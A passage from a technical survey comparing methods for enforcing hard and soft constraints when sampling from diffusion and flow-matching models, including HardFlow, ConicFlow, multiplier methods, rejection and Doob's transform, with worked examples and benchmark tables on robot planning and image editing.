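When there is no cost, z is the projection of x̂, so HardFlow projects the predicted output instead of the noisy sample, then applies only the fraction s′ of that change. The estimated noise stays in the sample, which avoids the smooth black patch.

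Suppose the safe set is x ≥ 0, y = −1 and s′ = 0.5. If the drift at y is 3, the predicted output is 0.5, so HardFlow makes no correction, whereas ordinary projection would move the sample to 0. If the drift is 1, the predicted output is −0.5, and HardFlow moves the sample by 0.25 to −0.75.

At the last step, s′ = 1, so the sample moves to z itself. Li and colleagues use this to prove that the output is safe whenever the software finds a safe z in that step, even if every earlier prediction was poor.

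HardFlow's final step enforces the constraint itself, so its approximations affect how large the corrections are but not whether the sample is safe. Gadginmath and colleagues are therefore wrong about safety when they reply that HardFlow's guarantee holds only "up to a separate approximation error". They contrast it with their own filter, which keeps the sample in a tube at every step. Their criticism applies better to the code for the constricting tube, which enforces a linear estimate of its safety condition.

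HardFlow approximates the best total correction, and Li and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Their bound has one term for changes in the predicted output between steps and another for ignoring future corrections. It stays finite but doesn't go to zero as the steps get smaller. Without the cost C, the bound is about λκ², where κ is a limit on the correction needed at each step. The total penalty for corrections no larger than κ is already at most λκ²/2, so the bound is almost uninformative for a pure safety filter.

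### Looking several steps ahead

*ConicFlow* (Khalafi, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same control problem but plans several steps at a time. At each sampling step, it plans the next H steps and carries out only the first. One version checks the constraint at the end of the planned steps. The other uses a flow map, a network trained to jump directly from one sampling time to another, to predict where the unfiltered model would go from there.

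The example that starts at x = −4 with no drift shows why planning ahead helps. The sample must reach 0 by s = 1, and the smallest total squared correction is 16, from a steady speed of 4. With ten sampling steps and exact solutions, the totals are:

| Method | Total squared correction |
|---|---|
| Planning one step ahead | 160 |
| Planning four steps ahead | 23.4 |
| Planning eight steps ahead | 16.1 |
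| HardFlow, correcting in every step | 26.0 |
| HardFlow, correcting in the second half only | 71.7 |
| Barrier filter with a linear tube | 16 |

Plain one-step planning makes the whole correction at once. HardFlow also plans one step ahead, but it does much better because it applies only part of each correction. The linear tube happens to give the best possible answer here. It wouldn't if the model's own drift were about to bring the sample into the safe set, because the tube doesn't account for future drift.

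ConicFlow handles constraints with multipliers, one adjustable weight μ per constraint:

μ ← max(0, μ − ηh)

with η a positive step size. The weight grows while a constraint is violated and falls when there is room to spare. Between updates of μ, the method finds the path that best balances reward, correction size and weighted violations.

Khalafi and colleagues prove that planning H of N steps ahead does worse than planning the whole run by at most a constant times (N − H)/N. The constant for the flow-map version is smaller when the remaining flow doesn't amplify disturbances much. They also prove that after K updates of the multipliers per step, the final violation is at most proportional to 1/√K, so unlike HardFlow's last step, a finite number of updates doesn't guarantee exact safety. Cutting that bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many updates.

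These results assume convex constraints and an affine flow, in which the drift is a matrix times the sample plus a constant. An affine flow turns Gaussian noise into another Gaussian, so useful image generators don't have affine flows. The theorems explain the design but don't guarantee how it behaves on real models.

*MintFlow* (2026) also keeps the change small, but intervenes only once. It looks for the smallest change δ to an intermediate sample that makes the unmodified flow end at a safe output. It chooses when to intervene by balancing the size of the change against its side effects. If the remaining flow multiplies disturbances by 20, a change of 0.05 is enough to move the output by 1, but the flow may amplify unwanted side effects as well. The paper reports that the method stays much closer to the model's distribution than other constrained samplers, with competitive constraint satisfaction.

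### Multipliers during sampling

The primal-dual method of Zhang and colleagues also uses multipliers, but it doesn't plan ahead or solve an optimisation problem at each step. It adds a term proportional to μ∇h to the ordinary sampling step, then updates μ by the rule above. Their augmented Lagrangian method adds a second term, proportional to the current violation, and gives that term more weight as sampling proceeds.

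The multiplier keeps a memory of past violations, which can make the sample overshoot. In the example that starts at −4, suppose the speed equals μ, μ starts at zero, and the updates are continuous. The sample then follows

x(s) = −4 cos(√η s)

until μ returns to zero. With η = 1, the sample ends at −2.16, which is still unsafe. With η = 10, it crosses the boundary at s = 0.5 and stops at x = 4, well inside the safe set. This may be part of the reason why multipliers left more room for tracking errors than projection did in the Swimmer test.

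Zhang and colleagues prove that their primal-dual method converges to a locally optimal distribution as the number of steps goes to infinity. The constraint in that theorem applies to an average over samples, so paths with plenty of clearance can offset one deep inside an obstacle. To constrain each sample, they suggest averaging only the violations. Where they need a smooth formula, they replace the violation with g/(1 + e^(−g)), where g = −h. This formula is negative for safe samples, so they can still offset unsafe ones, though to a lesser extent. If half the samples are unsafe by 0.4 and the other half are safe by 1.28, the average is slightly negative and the constraint counts as satisfied.

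In practice the violations were small and the method was fast:

| Method | Small maze: violation | Seconds per step | Large maze: violation | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 7.316 | 0.0016 | 12.400 | 0.0022 |
| *SafeDiffuser* | 0.000 | 0.1208 | 0.000 | 0.2219 |
| Projection | 0.000 | 0.0107 | 0.000 | 0.0083 |
| Primal-dual | 0.013 | 0.0017 | 0.069 | 0.0028 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.002 | 0.0018 | 0.033 | 0.0029 |

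In the small maze, *SafeDiffuser* also moved the path about four times as far from the original as the other three methods did. In the large maze, all four moved it by about the same amount.

### Sampling the conditioned distribution

The methods described so far repair unsafe samples, which changes the relative frequency of safe outputs. Rejection avoids this by discarding unsafe outputs and drawing again. It takes 1/P(safe) runs on average. If one output in ten is safe, that average is ten runs, but about one time in a hundred it takes more than 44. If 100 waypoints must all be safe and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, the average is about 170 runs. If the constraint is an exact equality, P(safe) is normally zero and rejection never finishes.

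Doob's transform, named after the mathematician Joseph Doob, produces the same distribution in a single run of a noisy sampler. By Bayes' rule, the probability of moving from x to y, given that the run will end safely, is

p(y | x) × P(safe | y) / P(safe | x)

The transform makes moves more likely when they raise the chance of a safe ending. For a very short step, p(y | x) is a narrow Gaussian, and multiplying it by this ratio shifts its centre by g²∇log P(safe | x, s) Δs. Dividing by Δs gives the correction that produces the conditioned distribution. This correction is also the formula for classifier guidance with w = 1 and a perfect classifier, so soft guidance can in principle reach the ideal result.

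Suppose there is no drift, g = 1 and the output is safe if x ≥ 0. At s = 0.75, a sample at x = −0.5 has a 16 per cent chance of ending safely and receives a correction of 3.05. A sample at x = 0.5 has an 84 per cent chance and still receives a correction of 0.58. At x = 2, the correction is only 0.0003.

For a large model, the transform relies on a learned estimate of P(safe | x, s). Errors in that estimate change the distribution and can let unsafe outputs through. Finite steps with Gaussian noise can also let unsafe outputs through, so the output needs a final check. In flow matching, g = 0, so the correction vanishes. The only way to condition an unmodified flow is to choose different starting noise.

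Particle methods can use a rougher estimate of P(safe). They run many samples, or particles, in parallel. After each step, they weight each particle by how much its estimated chance of safety has changed, then copy particles with high weights and drop those with low ones. If four particles start with equal weights and their new weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the last gets 2.4 copies on average. At the end, unsafe particles get a weight of zero. Under standard conditions, the result approaches the conditioned distribution as the number of particles grows.

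A run with 100 particles takes about 100 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Repeated copying can leave only the descendants of a few early particles, which reduces variety. Sometimes no safe particle remains. The method also needs a noisy sampler, because copies in a deterministic flow would stay identical.

### Tests against rivals

Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison, adapting several methods to the same flow models and running 50 trials of each task. The three tasks were to move a robot arm around obstacles, move a ball through a maze, and control a simulated fluid equation while keeping its values within limits. OC-Flow, in the table, is a soft method that optimises the whole sampling run.

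| Method | Arm: safe trials | Maze: safe trials | Fluid: safe trials | Arm: seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0.06 |
| Gradient guidance | 18% | 88% | 64% | 0.99 |
| OC-Flow | 14% | 4% | 22% | 0.85 |
| Projection, every step | 46% | 22% | 100% | 0.35 |
| Projection, second half | 76% | 30% | 100% | 0.24 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.12 |
| HardFlow | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.19 |

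HardFlow was clearly the best, but the robot figures count what happened when the robot carried out its plans, so they depend on more than whether the plans satisfied the constraints. When the researchers removed HardFlow's penalty on large corrections, only 10 per cent of arm trials were safe, although the safety proof for the plans doesn't depend on that penalty. The robot probably couldn't follow the resulting plans. Step-by-step projection may have failed in the same way, since it too should end with a safe plan if the solver works.

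HardFlow's safety also depended on when it began correcting. It was safe in every arm trial when correction began at the start, after 20 per cent of the steps or after half of them, but in only 84 per cent of trials when it corrected only for the last fifth of the steps.

The results for the augmented Lagrangian method conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found almost no violations in their mazes. Li and colleagues gave every method ten sampling steps on the robot tasks, which may be too few for the multipliers to build up.

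*HardFlow* also compares its method with *SafeFlowMatcher*. Both methods were safe in every maze trial, but HardFlow took 4.1 seconds per plan and SafeFlowMatcher took 7.6. On the arm, SafeFlowMatcher was never safe, which the paper attributes to the complicated shape of the safe set. The paper notes that the barrier method needs careful tuning, but doesn't report how much tuning it received.

An image-editing test compared HardFlow with two soft methods, OC-Flow and gradient guidance, which only penalise violations and were weak by design. The task was to change a face to match a prompt while keeping its measured difference from the original below 0.06. HardFlow met the limit in every edit, OC-Flow in 3 per cent and gradient guidance in none. The soft methods' penalty was fixed at the square of the excess over the limit. OC-Flow's average difference of 0.082 gives a penalty of about 0.0005,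 which is tiny compared with a prompt-matching score of 0.322. A heavier penalty would probably have reduced the violations.

The same team tested a form of rejection on the arm. For each plan, they drew 64 candidates in parallel, discarded the unsafe ones and kept the safe plan with the lowest cost. This took no longer than drawing a single plan and raised the share of safe trials from 6 to 50 per cent. A trial involves about eight plans, so if their risks were independent, a typical plan would be safe about 70 per cent of the time, and at least one of 64 candidates would almost always be safe. The remaining failures must come from a few difficult positions where nearly every candidate hits something, or from the robot not following its plan.

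Khalafi and colleagues then tested ConicFlow against HardFlow on image editing with the large model FLUX.1-dev. They required a preference score for the edited image to exceed the original's by 10 to 50 per cent. ConicFlow met nearly all of these requirements with up to 20 times less total squared correction than HardFlow. HardFlow met fewer as the threshold rose, and its images developed visible noise. The misses are consistent with HardFlow's theorem, which assumes that the solver finds a safe output in the last step; with a neural network as the constraint, the solver evidently sometimes failed to find one.

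Another comparison measured the gain in reward for the same amount of correction, with no hard constraint. ConicFlow gained more than HardFlow on both scores reported, with 6.2 against 1.7 on one but only 0.130 against 0.118 on the other. Each figure is an average over four combinations of prompt and random seed. FMRG, a soft-guidance method, came close to ConicFlow on a two-dimensional problem where small corrections were enough, but fell behind when the reward was highest far from the training data.

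In each of these comparisons, the team that developed one method also ran the competing methods. An independent test with every method tuned equally would be more convincing.

### Choosing a method

Rejection sampling is usually the best choice when most outputs are already safe. If 90 per cent are safe, it takes 1.1 runs on average to get a safe one. It also needs no gradient and leaves the relative frequencies of safe outputs unchanged. When the limits are simple and permanent, it is worth building a model for the domain they define. Soft guidance is suitable for preferences that the sampler may sometimes violate.

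A barrier filter suits a pretrained model when the constraint is simple and differentiable and there is little time per step, especially if the filter has a closed form. HardFlow is a better choice when the constraint is complicated, a solver can handle it, and the output must also score well on another objective. ConicFlow is promising for constraints defined by a neural network, as long as small violations are acceptable or a final check can catch them. Projection or *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching* is the natural choice for physical equalities that must hold exactly. Multipliers suit fast replanning if a second filter protects the robot as it moves.

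| Method | What it enforces, and when | What the designer must know | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft guidance | A preference, usually throughout sampling | A score with a gradient | None for a single output | A gradient per step, often through the network |
| Projection | The full constraint, at every step or at the end | How to find the nearest safe point | Safe output if the last projection succeeds | From a simple formula to a slow solver |
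| Bounded-domain model | The domain, throughout training and sampling | The domain, before training | Every output lies in the domain | Training a new model |
| Barrier filter with a tube | A constraint that tightens at every step | h and its gradient | Safe output if each step meets the exact condition | A closed form or a quadratic program per step |
| HardFlow | The constraint on the predicted output, often only in later steps | A constraint that a solver can handle | Safe output if the last solve succeeds | A second network run and a solve per corrected step |
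| ConicFlow | The constraint at the end of a planned section or on the predicted output | h and its gradient | Violation shrinks with more updates, for affine flows and convex constraints | Repeated optimisation over several steps |
| Constrained Diffusers (multiplier versions) | An average constraint, through adjustable pushes | h and its gradient | Local optimum in the limit of infinitely many steps | Close to unfiltered sampling |
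| Rejection | The full constraint, on finished outputs | Only how to check an output | Exact conditioned distribution | 1/P(safe) runs on average |
| Particle methods | Chance of safety during sampling, full constraint at the end | A check and a rough estimate of P(safe) | Conditioned distribution in the limit of many particles | One run per particle |
| Doob's transform | Chance of a safe ending, at every step | P(safe) for every noisy sample | Exact conditioned distribution with exact P(safe) and continuous time | Training an estimator, plus its gradient at each step |
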